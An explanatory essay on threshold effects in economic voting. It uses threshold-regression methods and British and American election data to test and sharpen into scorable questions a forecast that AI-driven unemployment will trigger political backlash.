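# Thresholds in economic voting and forecasting when AI job losses will change policy

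## Economic voting and the shapes a response can take

Economic voting is the tendency of voters to reward or punish the governing party for the state of the economy. Researchers have measured it with statistical models since about 1970, and they agree that the incumbent (the party or person in office at the time of the election) usually loses votes when incomes stagnate or unemployment climbs. They agree much less about the form of this response. The incumbent's losses might grow in proportion to the economic decline, or voters might tolerate a good deal of decline and then turn sharply once an economic indicator passes some value. A threshold is a value at which the political response changes form. Whether thresholds exist matters for forecasting politics from economic data, and so for estimating how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) would have to destroy before people mobilize and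 governments change course.

The modern literature starts with the political scientist Gerald Kramer, who in 1971 fitted an equation to American congressional elections from 1896 to 1964. *Voting and the Macroeconomy* (Hibbs 2006), a review of the field, reports that in Kramer's estimates the president's party gained 4 to 5 points of the vote for each extra point of growth in real income per head. Inflation and changes in unemployment seemed to add little once income was in the equation.

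An equation of this kind is a vote function. A popularity function instead explains a government's poll ratings, and unemployment is usually the variable that matters in it. Kirchgässner (2016), in *Voting and Popularity*, attributes the difference mainly to how often the data are published, since statistical offices release unemployment figures every month and income figures every quarter at best. Kirchgässner surveyed hundreds of these equations and considers it beyond doubt that the economy affects votes, but finds the size of the effect extremely unstable across countries and periods.

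### Looking back, and at whose fortunes

Most of this work assumes that voting is retrospective, meaning that voters judge the incumbent on past results. In the classic statement of this view, the political scientist V. O. Key argued that voters approve or reject what they have known and seldom flock to promises of the unknown. Voting can also be prospective, as in Anthony Downs's 1957 theory, where each citizen picks the party they expect to serve them better in the coming term and uses the incumbent's record only as a clue. The two are hard to separate in practice because voters predict the future mostly from the past.

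Voters still have good reason to judge a government on its past performance. They can't enforce its promises, so the best way to get effort from it is to set a standard and vote it out if it falls short. American presidential elections fit this argument well. In Hibbs's own model, income growth over the whole term explains about 90 percent of the variation in the vote in elections without a major war, and early quarters count almost as much as late ones. In Kirchgässner's wider survey, however, voters look back when a president seeks re-election, but much less when the president's party fields a new candidate.

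In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, Kinder and Kiewiet used surveys of American congressional voters from 1956 to 1976 to test whether people vote on their own finances, which researchers call egotropic or pocketbook voting. They found that personal economic grievances hardly mattered, and proposed that people vote instead on the state of the national economy, which they named sociotropic voting. Their sociotropic voter, in a line that Hibbs quotes, asks politicians "What have you done for the country lately?"

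Kramer objected that a single survey cannot settle the matter. A country has only one national economy at any one time, so differences in how respondents describe it come from the respondents. The political scientist Robert Erikson went further in a paper excerpted in *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025). He argued that people choose a party and then describe the economy to match, and that most of the remaining variation is noise.

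Better data have since revived the case for pocketbook voting. *Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg 2017) linked a survey of the 2010 Swedish election to respondents' tax records. The survey answers alone reproduced the usual sociotropic result, but when each household's actual income was added, the same voters weighed their own finances as heavily as the nation's. Party loyalty affected answers about both, but its effect was twice as strong on answers about the country. The study covers one election in a small, open economy, though Swedish voters had resembled voters elsewhere in earlier survey-only studies.

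A third possibility lies between the two. In *Sociotropic voting and the media* (Good Authority, 2010), Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg noted that researchers knew opinions of the national economy were correlated with votes, but not where people got those opinions. In *Mecro-Economic Voting* (2014), they proposed that voters learn about the national economy from the fortunes of people like themselves. When they asked respondents to estimate the unemployment rate, the estimates followed the economic conditions of people similar to the respondent and were also correlated with vote choice. In data over time, a state's unemployment rate tracked how its residents rated the national economy and the president. If this is right, a layoff leads people in circumstances similar to the laid-off worker's to revise their view of the national economy.

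Such an audience would help explain how vote swings can exceed the number of people directly hurt, a puzzle that the economist George Stigler raised in 1973. His example was a three-point rise in unemployment, which at any one moment leaves three more people out of work for every hundred in the labor force, and fewer than three for every hundred adults. For them alone to produce even a three-point swing, every one of them would have to be a former supporter of the incumbent who has stopped supporting them.

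Part of the answer is that the monthly rate undercounts the people who lose work over a year. According to the reply in *Comments on Stigler's Paper* (1973), a three-point rise means that an extra 12 percent of adult male workers go through a costly spell of unemployment within the year. That still doesn't account for all the votes the incumbent loses. If 12 percent of all voters had such a spell, half of them had backed the incumbent and a quarter of that half switched, the incumbent would lose 1.5 points. The rest of the loss has to come from people who kept their jobs.

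Some experimental evidence supports a response that wide. Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025), in *Processing macroeconomic signals*, gave people in Germany, Sweden and the United States hypothetical economic figures and asked whether they would vote for a government responsible for them. Higher unemployment lowered support. Being unemployed, or afraid of losing a job, made almost no difference to how strongly people reacted. Hypothetical questions are a weak guide to real votes, but the pattern is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

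Voters also have to think the government had something to do with it. Kramer assumed that they respond only to the part of economic change that politicians can influence. If so, an analyst who sees only total change will measure a slope that is too flat. It will equal the true slope multiplied by G / (G + E), where G is the variance of the part politicians can influence and E is the variance of the rest. If G and E are equal, the measured slope is half the true one. Duch and Stevenson (2008) built their study of 165 election surveys in 19 countries on a similar idea, and found that economic voting varies a great deal with political context. Kirchgässner cites contrary work in which voters blamed governments for imported downturns as readily as for domestic ones. Either way, a slope or threshold from one country is an unreliable guide to another.

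### Four shapes

Let x be the rise in the unemployment rate over the incumbent's term and L(x) the incumbent's loss of vote share, both in percentage points. Most of the responses researchers have in mind take one of four shapes.

- A straight line: L(x) = bx. Each extra point of unemployment costs the same b points of the vote.
- A kink: L(x) = bx + c · max(0, x − T). The slope is b up to the threshold T and b + c beyond it. The response gets steeper at T but does not leap.
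- A jump: L(x) = bx up to T, and bx + J beyond it. The loss leaps by J as soon as unemployment passes the threshold.
- A smooth S-curve: L(x) = M / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/w)) − M / (1 + e^(m/w)). The loss builds slowly, grows fastest at m and then levels off. The second term only makes the loss zero when unemployment has not risen. There is no exact threshold, but the smaller w is, the more the curve looks like a jump at m.

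One much-discussed idea, grievance asymmetry, is that the response has a kink at zero, so that bad economic news hurts incumbents more than equally good news helps them. John Mueller, who estimated the first popularity function for American presidents in 1970, could make the economic variable work only by assuming that a slump hurts a president but a boom does not help.

All four shapes can come from the same sort of voter. Kramer's voter keeps the incumbent as long as performance is "satisfactory" and otherwise votes for the opposition, so each individual's response is a jump. The shape of the total depends on where people's limits lie. Among a hundred voters, if one more reaches their limit with each extra point of unemployment, the total is a straight line with a slope of one. If two reach it with each point beyond the second, the line has a kink at two. If four share a limit just above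 two points, in addition to the one voter per point, the total jumps by four there. If limits cluster loosely around three points, the total is an S-curve.

In 1978 the economist Ray Fair showed that vote share responds to the economy in a straight line if all voters give the economy the same weight and the remaining differences between them are evenly spread. The second assumption sounds implausible, since most human differences cluster around the middle. Hibbs thinks it does little harm, because bell-shaped differences produce an S-curve that is nearly straight while the incumbent's share is between 35 and 65 percent, as it is in most elections. On a logistic S-curve, for example, the slope at 35 percent of the vote is 91 percent of the slope at 50 percent. But this assumes a single broad bell curve for the whole electorate. If a smaller group of voters have similar thresholds, the response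 can bend well inside that range.

### Where the shapes part

Suppose the incumbent loses one point of the vote for each point that unemployment rises. In the kinked version, the loss per point doubles once unemployment has risen more than two points. In the version with a jump, the incumbent loses four extra points once the rise exceeds two. The S-curve has M = 10, m = 3 and w = 1.

| Rise in unemployment (points) | Straight line | Kink | Jump | S-curve |
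|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |

For rises of one and two points, the columns for the line, the kink and the jump are identical, so no number of elections in that range could tell them apart. The S-curve is within a third of a point of them. At five points, the three losses are 5, 8 and 9 points, a difference that can decide who governs. In a two-party race, an incumbent who starts with 56 percent keeps office with 51 percent under the straight line, but loses it with 48 under the kink or 47 under the jump. At six points, the kink and the jump give the same loss, so an election there would be evidence against the straight line but could not distinguish between the other two.

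Few elections have followed a rise of five points, and the samples are small even when all elections are counted. Kramer had 31 observations, Fair 16, and Hibbs's later papers 12 or 14. Other events also affect the results. Hibbs estimates that American deaths in Korea and Vietnam cost the president's party about 11 points in 1952 and again in 1968, which is more than any loss in the table. One such election near a supposed threshold could make a jump appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

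Experiments can test conditions that have not occurred, but Christensen and colleagues kept their hypothetical changes in unemployment between a fall of two points and a rise of four, to match the past forty years in their three countries. They also fitted straight lines, so their results can't show whether the response has a kink or a jump. Threshold regression estimates the threshold from the data, along with the slopes on either side, but it is also limited by the lack of historical data on larger changes.

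So the popularity of the straight line is only weak evidence for it. Kirchgässner remarks that most researchers assume it without further thought, although vote functions are "intrinsically non-linear" and a line is only an approximation around some point. That point moves when average conditions change. A forecaster who takes a slope estimated from decades of mild recessions and extends it to a much larger shock is guessing.

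Lost votes also don't automatically lead to new laws. A policy window is a short period when a large policy change that opponents had blocked becomes possible. A heavy defeat for the incumbent or the fear of defeat can open one, but it may close before legislators pass anything.

A reliable threshold would mainly give a forecaster earlier warning, because elections come every few years and unemployment figures come every month. With a known threshold, the forecaster can split a hard political question into two easier ones: how likely is unemployment to pass the threshold, and how likely is the political event on either side of it? Say the chance of passing is 20 percent, and the event has a 60 percent chance beyond the threshold and a 5 percent chance below it. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 percent. When unemployment passes the threshold, the forecast rises to 60 percent,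 perhaps a year or more before anyone votes. If the political response instead rose in a straight line with unemployment, no single month's figure could justify such a large change. But the threshold has to be fairly exact. If it might lie anywhere between a rise of two points and a rise of five, a forecaster who sees a rise of three can't tell whether the country has passed it.

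## Stating the forecast so that it can be scored

In May 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall predicted in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that real backlash to AI would begin once US unemployment had risen by at least two percentage points and the public had a clear story that blamed AI.

Hall counts dislike of AI as a backlash only if it includes "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies", and in May he saw little sign of them. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name their most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI. Hall also collected the AI bills that state legislators proposed or passed over three years. Those about work were modest, and most would limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or make hiring and firing decisions. Democrats and Republicans both favor regulating AI in general, but they split when pollsters ask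 about specifics.

Hall calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary" and says he is speculating. He reasons from recent estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the incumbent party's vote by about one point. A two-point rise would then lower the Republican vote by two points in 2028, enough to have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. Hall adds that the link between the economy and the vote has weakened as politics has polarized, and that the estimates come from times when unemployment mostly rose as the economy shrank. The one-for-one rate may not hold if AI destroys jobs during a boom.

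### Where the two points come from

A one-for-one rate is a straight line, so the effect does not jump at two points. Two points looks like a threshold only because recent elections have been close. At the same rate, one point would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each and would have lost without them. Each point of the vote that moves from one party to the other changes the margin by two.

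The calculation is easy to do in general. Suppose forecasters expect the incumbent party to win 51 percent of the two-party vote, which is close to Trump's share in 2024, and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If unemployment rises by x points, the expected share is 51 − x. The chance that the party ends up below half is

Φ((50 − (51 − x)) / 3) = Φ((x − 1) / 3),

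where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With no rise in unemployment the chance of losing is Φ(−0.33), or 37 percent. With a two-point rise it is Φ(0.33), or 63 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a party that starts at 54 percent.

| Rise in unemployment (points) | Chance of losing, starting from 51% | Chance of losing, starting from 54% |
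|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 63% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% |
| 5 | 91% | 63% |

For a party that starts at 51 percent, the chance of losing goes up by about 13 points with the first added point of unemployment, 13 with the second and 12 with the third, with no jump at two. A party that starts at 54 percent is still the clear favorite after a two-point rise, and needs a five-point rise to face the same risk that the first party faces after two. The voters behave identically in both columns. Majority rule does create a jump in who governs at roughly half the vote (not exactly half, because American presidents win through the electoral college). But the rise in unemployment that brings a party to that point depends on its lead, and because any forecast is uncertain, the forecast chance of losing rises gradually.

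So Hall's threshold is not a kink or a jump in how voters respond. He also calculates it for votes, although his forecast is about demands for punitive policy, and he does not estimate how those demands respond to unemployment.

### Five events that can pass for backlash

The political scientist Kyle Saunders replied within days in *AIPolitics 15*. He agreed that no wave of job losses had arrived, but argued that a political and cultural backlash had, and that Hall was measuring a different layer of politics. His evidence was mostly about elites. It included a *New York Times* writer's essay on "AI populism" and reporting on how AI companies were already trying to manage public opinion.

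Events since then have helped Saunders's case. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that by August, candidates in both parties were running against the data centers that run AI. Chuck Gray, who won the Republican primary for Wyoming's House seat, called for a federal ban, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for state and federal moratoriums. These demands are concrete and punitive, and they came without a rise in unemployment, which fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

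Hall had already argued in May that data centers are only one part of AI, and he thought there was a good argument that people oppose them for the same reasons they oppose any big project near their homes. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) partly supports this, since the concerns it lists are electricity rates, water use and how many jobs the sites create. Hall's forecast has therefore either already failed or not yet been tested, depending on whether a demand to ban data centers counts as backlash to AI.

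"The policy window opens" is also ambiguous. It may refer to any of five events: a rise in salience, a swing in the vote, mobilization, the introduction of bills, or a sharp policy shift that becomes law. A forecaster has to pick one, and each needs its own evidence.

Disapproval of AI can be widespread while its salience is low. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans hold that view. Yet in the September 2026 figures from Gallup's monthly series *Most Important Problem*, only 1 percent named advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The format of the question also matters. Gallup lets people answer in their own words, while Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave them a list that included AI, which 2 percent put first and another 2 percent second. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked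 AI 29th of 39 issues in January, though it had gained more importance over the year than any other. A forecaster who doesn't name the poll in advance can later choose one that supports either answer.

Gallup's series is the best candidate because it is long and can clearly register a shock. Mentions of economic problems rose from 22 percent in October 2007 to 86 percent in February 2009. However, it has no separate category for AI, only "advancement of computers/technology", and a person who loses a job to AI may well answer "jobs". Sampling error also matters near a cut-off. Gallup (2026) interviews about 1,200 adults and gives a margin of error of ±4 points, or about ±2.4 for an answer that 10 percent of people give. Suppose the cut-off is 10 percent, the share that named immigration in September, and the true figure is 8 percent. One poll would still reach 10 after rounding about one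 time in eleven. Requiring two polls in a row is worthwhile because both would reach it less than one time in a hundred.

A vote swing is easy to verify but is weak evidence of AI's effects. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), while unemployment was falling. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, a party forecast to win 51 percent of the vote will get less than 49 percent about one time in four even if unemployment doesn't change.

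Mobilization has already happened over data centers. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 measures about them on ballots in November 2026, and voters sided against data centers in all but one. At the time, only 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named technology as the top problem, so mobilization can come before national salience. A forecast about job losses has to count only measures that concern jobs, because otherwise the event will have occurred before the forecast begins.

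A single member of Congress can introduce a bill on any subject, so one bill is a poor signal unless the forecast also requires a minimum number of cosponsors. Whoever scores the forecast can decide which bills are punitive by comparing them with the demands Hall expects: moratoriums on AI in particular sectors, a rule that workers must consent to automation, much heavier taxes than the AI companies have proposed, and intervention in the structure of the largest of those companies.

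The forecast also needs a minimum for what counts as a sharp policy shift. PBS reported that some governors had halted sales-tax exemptions for new data centers, and that other states were trying to make the centers pay for their own electricity supply. Those are real policy changes, but they are state measures about land, power and tax breaks. In the table below, the minimum is a federal law. Large spending on displaced workers counts as well as punitive measures, because a government might respond to job losses with money instead of bans.

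| Event | Indicator | Data source | Cut-off | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Share naming advancing technology as the most important problem | Gallup, monthly | 10 percent or more, two polls in a row | Poll of December 2028 |
| Vote swing | Incumbent party's share of the two-party presidential vote | Certified state results | At least 2 points below its 2024 share | Election of November 7, 2028 |
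| Mobilization | Statewide ballot measures to restrict or tax the replacement of workers by AI | State election offices | On the ballot in at least three states | Election of November 7, 2028 |
| Bills introduced | House bill containing at least one demand from Hall's list, with job losses as a stated reason | Congress.gov, the public record of bills | 50 cosponsors | December 31, 2028 |
| Sharp policy shift | Federal law containing such a demand, or new spending on workers displaced by AI | Text of the law and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate | President's signature; for spending, $50 billion or more in one year | December 31, 2028 |

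These cut-offs are judgment calls, as arbitrary as Hall's two points. Another forecaster might choose 100 cosponsors or $20 billion. Settling them before anyone knows the outcome matters more than the exact values.

### Rewriting Hall's forecast

"Backlash" now has five possible replacements. The bill with 50 cosponsors comes closest to what Hall describes because it is a concrete demand that has not yet become law. Two other parts of the forecast are still hard to score.

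Hall does not say what base "rises" is measured from. A two-point rise from November 2025 means an unemployment rate of 6.5 percent, but from November 2026 it means 6.0. The Sahm rule, a recession signal that Fortune (2025) describes, compares the three-month average unemployment rate with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months, and a rise of half a point sets it off. A forecaster could use the same comparison with a two-point threshold, but it would miss a slow shock. If unemployment rose by 0.7 points a year for three years, the total would be 2.1 points and the signal would never go off. A fixed base works better here. The rates for September, October and November 2026 were 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 percent, which average 4.1, so the cut-off becomes a three-month average of 6.1 percent.

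The question should specify the rates as first published, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics will revise its seasonally adjusted figures in January 2027 and could change any from the last five years. It also needs a rule for missing months, since the federal government shutdown left no data for October 2025.

The "clear narrative" is harder to score. In May, Hall could barely see any effect of AI in the job figures. Less than a month later, Garekar (2026) wrote in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that AI was beginning to displace workers "at a visible scale" and that Washington was scrambling to respond. Readers of the two pieces would disagree about whether the narrative had formed. The narrative also doesn't have to be true. One forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it so far.

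For a political forecast, whether voters blame AI for unemployment matters more than whether AI caused it, and a poll can measure that blame. Existing polls don't quite do so. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A worker can have that fear without blaming AI for the unemployment rate. The forecaster needs a question such as "What is the main reason unemployment has risen?", with a fixed list of answers that includes AI, and may have to pay a pollster to ask it.

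Relying on the AI companies for this or any other indicator would be unwise. Saunders points out that Anthropic is selective in publishing data on how people use its models, and that OpenAI has reportedly held back internal research, including long-run economic forecasting. If a company stops publishing a series, a forecast that depends on it may be impossible to score.

With those choices made, Hall's forecast becomes four questions:

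1. Will the average US unemployment rate over three consecutive months, as first published, reach 6.1 percent by December 31, 2027?
2. By the same date, will at least half of adults in a national poll of 1,000 or more name AI as the main reason unemployment has risen?
3. If the answer to both is yes, will a bill that fits the table gain its fiftieth House cosponsor after that and by December 31, 2028?
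4. Will such a bill gain its fiftieth cosponsor by December 31, 2028 without both conditions having come true first?

Two questions cover the bill because "if and when" contains two claims: that backlash will follow the job losses and the blame, and that it won't come before them. Either claim could be false while the other is true. If unemployment stays below 6.1 percent, as most economists' forecasts imply, question 3 can't be scored, because nobody will learn whether backlash would have followed. Hall could then be right only in that no such bill got far while unemployment was low, which a forecaster with no threshold in mind might also have predicted.

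Each question also needs a probability, which Hall does not give. Forecasts like these are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to question 3 scores 0.01 if the bill gets its cosponsors and 0.81 if it doesn't. With Hall's original wording, two honest judges could disagree about which score to record for the same Congress. Hall also proposes self-activating triggers, which are commitments by AI companies to compensate workers once measured unemployment reaches a set level. Anyone who drafts one will have to settle the same issues of which base to use, how to handle revisions and how to test for blame.

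## Estimating a threshold and checking that it is real

Hall arrived at two points by reasoning from close elections, not by estimating a threshold from past behavior. Researchers who estimate thresholds by threshold regression usually follow procedures that the econometrician Bruce Hansen developed from 1996 onward.

### Fitting the model

As before, let x be the rise in unemployment over a term and L the incumbent's loss of vote share. Each election supplies one pair of values. The model is

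L = a + bx + (J + cx) · 1[x > T] + e,

where e stands for everything the equation leaves out. The term 1[x > T] is an indicator variable, which equals 1 when x is above the threshold T and 0 otherwise. Below T the line has the slope b, and above it the slope is b + c. The response leaps by J + cT at the threshold. If the researcher requires that leap to be zero, the model becomes a kink: L = a + bx + c · max(0, x − T).

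When T is known, ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Otherwise, the researcher also has to search for T. *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation* (Hansen 2000) describes the procedure, which is to fix T at one candidate value, fit the equation, record the sum of squared errors, and repeat for the other candidates. The estimate is the T with the smallest sum. When the model allows a jump, the researcher only needs to try values that occur in the data, because moving T between two neighboring observations doesn't change which observations are in each group.

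Here is the search on six invented elections, which followed rises in unemployment of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points and in which the incumbent lost 1.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 8 and 10 points respectively. I generated the losses from a response whose slope changes from 1 to 2 at a two-point rise in unemployment, then added some noise. To keep the arithmetic short, every line starts at zero and T is a whole number.

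| Candidate threshold | Slope below | Slope above | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 1.55 | 1.55 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 2.25 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 2.59 | 5.73 |

The search finds the correct threshold of two points, but three fits nearly as well. If the incumbent had lost 5 points instead of 7 in the fourth election, three would have fit best. That two-point difference in the loss is small next to the 11 points that Hibbs attributes to the Korean and Vietnam wars.

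### Testing against no threshold

Every candidate in the table beats the straight line. That is bound to happen, since the extra coefficient can only reduce the error. The question is whether the error falls by more than chance would produce, and the usual measure is

F = n(S₀ − S₁) / S₁,

where n is the number of observations, S₀ is the squared error of the straight line and S₁ that of the best threshold model. For one extra coefficient and a threshold chosen in advance, an ordinary significance test treats any F above 3.84 as significant, because chance alone exceeds that value only 5 percent of the time.

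The same test misleads after a search, because the researcher has computed F at many candidate thresholds and kept the largest value, which is often high by chance alone. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how high it tends to be when the unknown is the date of a change. In the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published under the same title, the 5 percent critical value for one coefficient is 8.68 if the search skips 15 percent of the sample at each end. A researcher who used 3.84 instead would find a threshold about one time in three in data that have none. The correction was needed because the original values for eight coefficients were too low, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent gave a false alarm 8.4 percent of the time.

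Andrews's value is a good benchmark, but in a threshold regression the exact figure depends on the data. Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, therefore proposed simulating it, a procedure now known as a bootstrap test:

1. Fit the straight line and keep its errors.
2. Multiply each error by a random number from a standard bell curve. This gives an artificial series that has no threshold but is about as noisy as the real one.
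3. Run the whole search on the artificial series and compute F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Count how often the artificial F exceeds the real one. That share is the p-value, the chance of so large an F if there is no threshold.

The test is fair because the artificial data go through the same search as the real data. It can also overturn a result, as when Hansen applied it to a threshold that another economist had reported in US output growth and found that chance could explain it. In the lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested whether an equation for GDP growth had changed at some unknown date. Andrews's method gave a p-value of 0.008, and the bootstrap gave 0.106.

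A relationship can still have a threshold when the test doesn't detect one. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, used 218 years of American data to look for the level of government debt beyond which economic growth slows. The best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8 percent of GDP, with an F of 5.66. The p-value would be below 0.02 in an ordinary table, but it was 0.15 with the bootstrap. Hansen then simulated data with a kink of about the estimated size, and the test detected it only about 70 percent of the time. Hansen concluded that the evidence was inconclusive.

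### How exact the location is

A threshold also needs a confidence interval. The researcher takes each candidate T and computes how much worse it fits than the best one:

LR(T) = n(S(T) − S₁) / S₁.

The interval contains every T for which LR is below a critical value. For a jump, Hansen's 95 percent value is 7.35. *New critical values for likelihood ratio inference of threshold regression* (Yu, 2026) showed that 7.35 excludes too few values of T when the researcher reports one unbroken interval, as most do, and that 5.99 is correct. For a kink, the usual 3.84 applies in large samples. By that standard, the invented elections leave two and three points as possible thresholds and exclude the rest, although six observations are far too few to trust any of these critical values.

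Kinks are harder to locate than jumps because the two lines almost coincide near the point where they meet. In the debt study, Hansen's 90 percent interval for the kink ran from 31 to 70 percent of GDP. Jumps can also be hard to locate. Hansen's 2000 paper tested whether poor and rich countries follow different growth paths, and estimated the dividing line at an income of $863 per working-age person in 1960. The 95 percent interval ran from $594 to $1,794 and contained 40 of the 96 countries, so nobody could say which group those 40 belonged to. A forecaster with a similarly uncertain unemployment threshold would have the same trouble classifying most of the months that matter for the forecast.

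Researchers often just assume a kink or a jump. *Robust Inference and Testing of Continuity in Threshold Regression Models* (2017) offers two tests for telling them apart and a confidence interval that is valid in either case.

### Kappe's study of British governments

Roland Kappe's *Asymmetric Evaluations* (2013) used Hansen's method to test for grievance asymmetry in Britain. Earlier researchers had assumed that voters treat any rise in unemployment as a loss and any fall as a gain. Kappe wanted to estimate the point dividing losses from gains, since voters might, for example, tolerate a slow rise.

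The monthly data run from 1979 to 2011, with 377 observations in the main model. The outcome is the share of people who told the pollster Ipsos MORI they were satisfied with how the government was running the country. Kappe models changes in that share using changes in unemployment two months earlier, the prime minister's own approval, consumer confidence, inflation, long-term interest rates and the stock market. The threshold search runs separately on each of these variables. Three of them gave a p-value below 0.1. Standard errors, which measure the typical size of the sampling error, are in parentheses.

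| Threshold variable | Estimated threshold | Bootstrap p-value | Slope below | Slope above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unemployment | −0.004 | 0.029 | −0.9 (1.9) | −6.4 (1.7) |
| Change in consumer confidence | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.105 (0.060) | 0.094 (0.065) |
| Change in long-term interest rate | −0.037 | 0.085 | 0.4 (0.6) | −0.6 (0.6) |

The unemployment threshold is almost exactly zero, as Kappe expected from the theory of loss aversion. Kappe's equation allows approval to jump at the threshold, but the estimated jump is only 0.02 points, so this is a kink. When unemployment rises by a tenth of a point in a month, government approval falls by roughly 0.6 points. An equal fall in unemployment raises approval by about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

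Consumer confidence has the strongest test result in the table, yet its two slopes are practically the same. This may be because the F statistics are averages over all eight coefficients in the equation. The F of 3.06 for unemployment would not be significant for a single coefficient, even without a search for the threshold. Multiplied by eight, it is 24.5, just above Andrews's 5 percent critical value of 23.82 for eight coefficients. The same calculation for consumer confidence gives 29.2, just above the 1 percent value of 28.55. Kappe does not describe the test this way, but the match is close. If this reading is right, a significant result means that at least one of the eight coefficients differs between the two groups of months, but not necessarily the slope in question.

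So the evidence for asymmetry rests on the gap between the two unemployment slopes, which is 6.415 − 0.937, or about 5.5. Kappe observes that one slope is significant and the other is not, but that does not show that they differ. The gap has its own standard error. Treating the two estimates as independent gives √(1.745² + 1.896²), or 2.6. They are probably not independent. The standard error of the single slope in Kappe's model without a threshold, 1.000, implies a covariance of about −1.3 between them, and this also reproduces that model's slope of −3.84. The standard error of the gap is then

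√(1.745² + 1.896² + 2 × 1.3) ≈ 3.0.

The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 11.4, which includes both zero and twice the estimate. A lenient reader could point out that theory predicted both the location and the direction, and use a one-sided test with no penalty for the search, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. With the penalty, the squared ratio of the gap to its standard error would have to reach 8.68 to be significant, but it is about 3.2.

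The threshold also hardly improves the fit. R-squared, the share of the variation that the model explains, is 0.74 with or without it. In a sample this large, a gap of 1.8 standard errors would raise R-squared by only about 0.002. Most of the 0.74 comes from the prime minister's approval, which moves closely with the government's. If bad news on jobs hurts the prime minister as well, including this variable also means that the unemployment slope leaves out that part of the damage.

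Kappe concludes that asymmetry erodes support for governments in the long run, because they lose more in bad months than they win back in good ones. The equation gives only weak support for this. It also contains a correction term, which each month closes about a fifth of any gap between the government's approval and the level usually associated with the prime minister's approval and consumer confidence. At that rate, governments recover half of a loss in about three months, unless the prime minister's approval or consumer confidence has fallen too.

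Kappe's threshold is also limited as a basis for a forecast about AI because it concerns the direction of change in a single month. In the model, a rise in unemployment from 4.0 to 4.1 percent has the same effect as a rise from 9.0 to 9.1. The study could therefore be right about asymmetry without providing any evidence that the public reacts more strongly once unemployment has risen by two points, or five.

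### Where small samples go wrong

Kappe had hundreds of months of data, but there were only 20 American presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly unemployment series begins in 1948, so it covers the full preceding term for 19 of them. Unemployment rose by two percentage points or more from one election November to the next in only three of those terms, which ended in 1976, 1992 and 2020. The incumbent's party lost all three elections. These losses are consistent with a threshold at two points, but other events could have caused each of them without the rise in unemployment. The 1976 election followed Watergate, a third candidate won about a fifth of the vote in 1992, and the 2020 election took place in a pandemic.

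Suppose a researcher fits a separate line to those three elections. The rises in unemployment were about 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 points, which are too close together to estimate a slope precisely. If other events move the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope has a standard error of 3 / √0.14, or about 8 points of the vote for each point of unemployment. That is about eight times the one-for-one rate that Hall used. Extending the line to a five-point rise gives a prediction with a standard error of more than 20 points.

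A search that leaves out 15 percent of the sample at each end must keep three elections above any candidate, so the highest threshold it can test here is just under two points. It would miss a true threshold at three. Dropping the rule would not help, because the estimate would then depend on one or two elections. Even when the threshold is inside the range of the data, there may be few observations on one side of it. Hansen (2012), in *NonLinear Time Series*, fitted a threshold model of American GDP growth that split the sample at annual growth of 0.18 percent. The standard error of the coefficient on housing starts, one of the predictors, was 2.3 above the threshold and 10.6 below it, where there were far fewer quarters.

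Monthly data only partly solve the problem, because months from the same recession share the same government and headlines. British unemployment rose mainly in and after three recessions between 1979 and 2011, so 377 monthly observations can contain only a few independent episodes. If the threshold disappears when one recession is left out, it describes only that recession.

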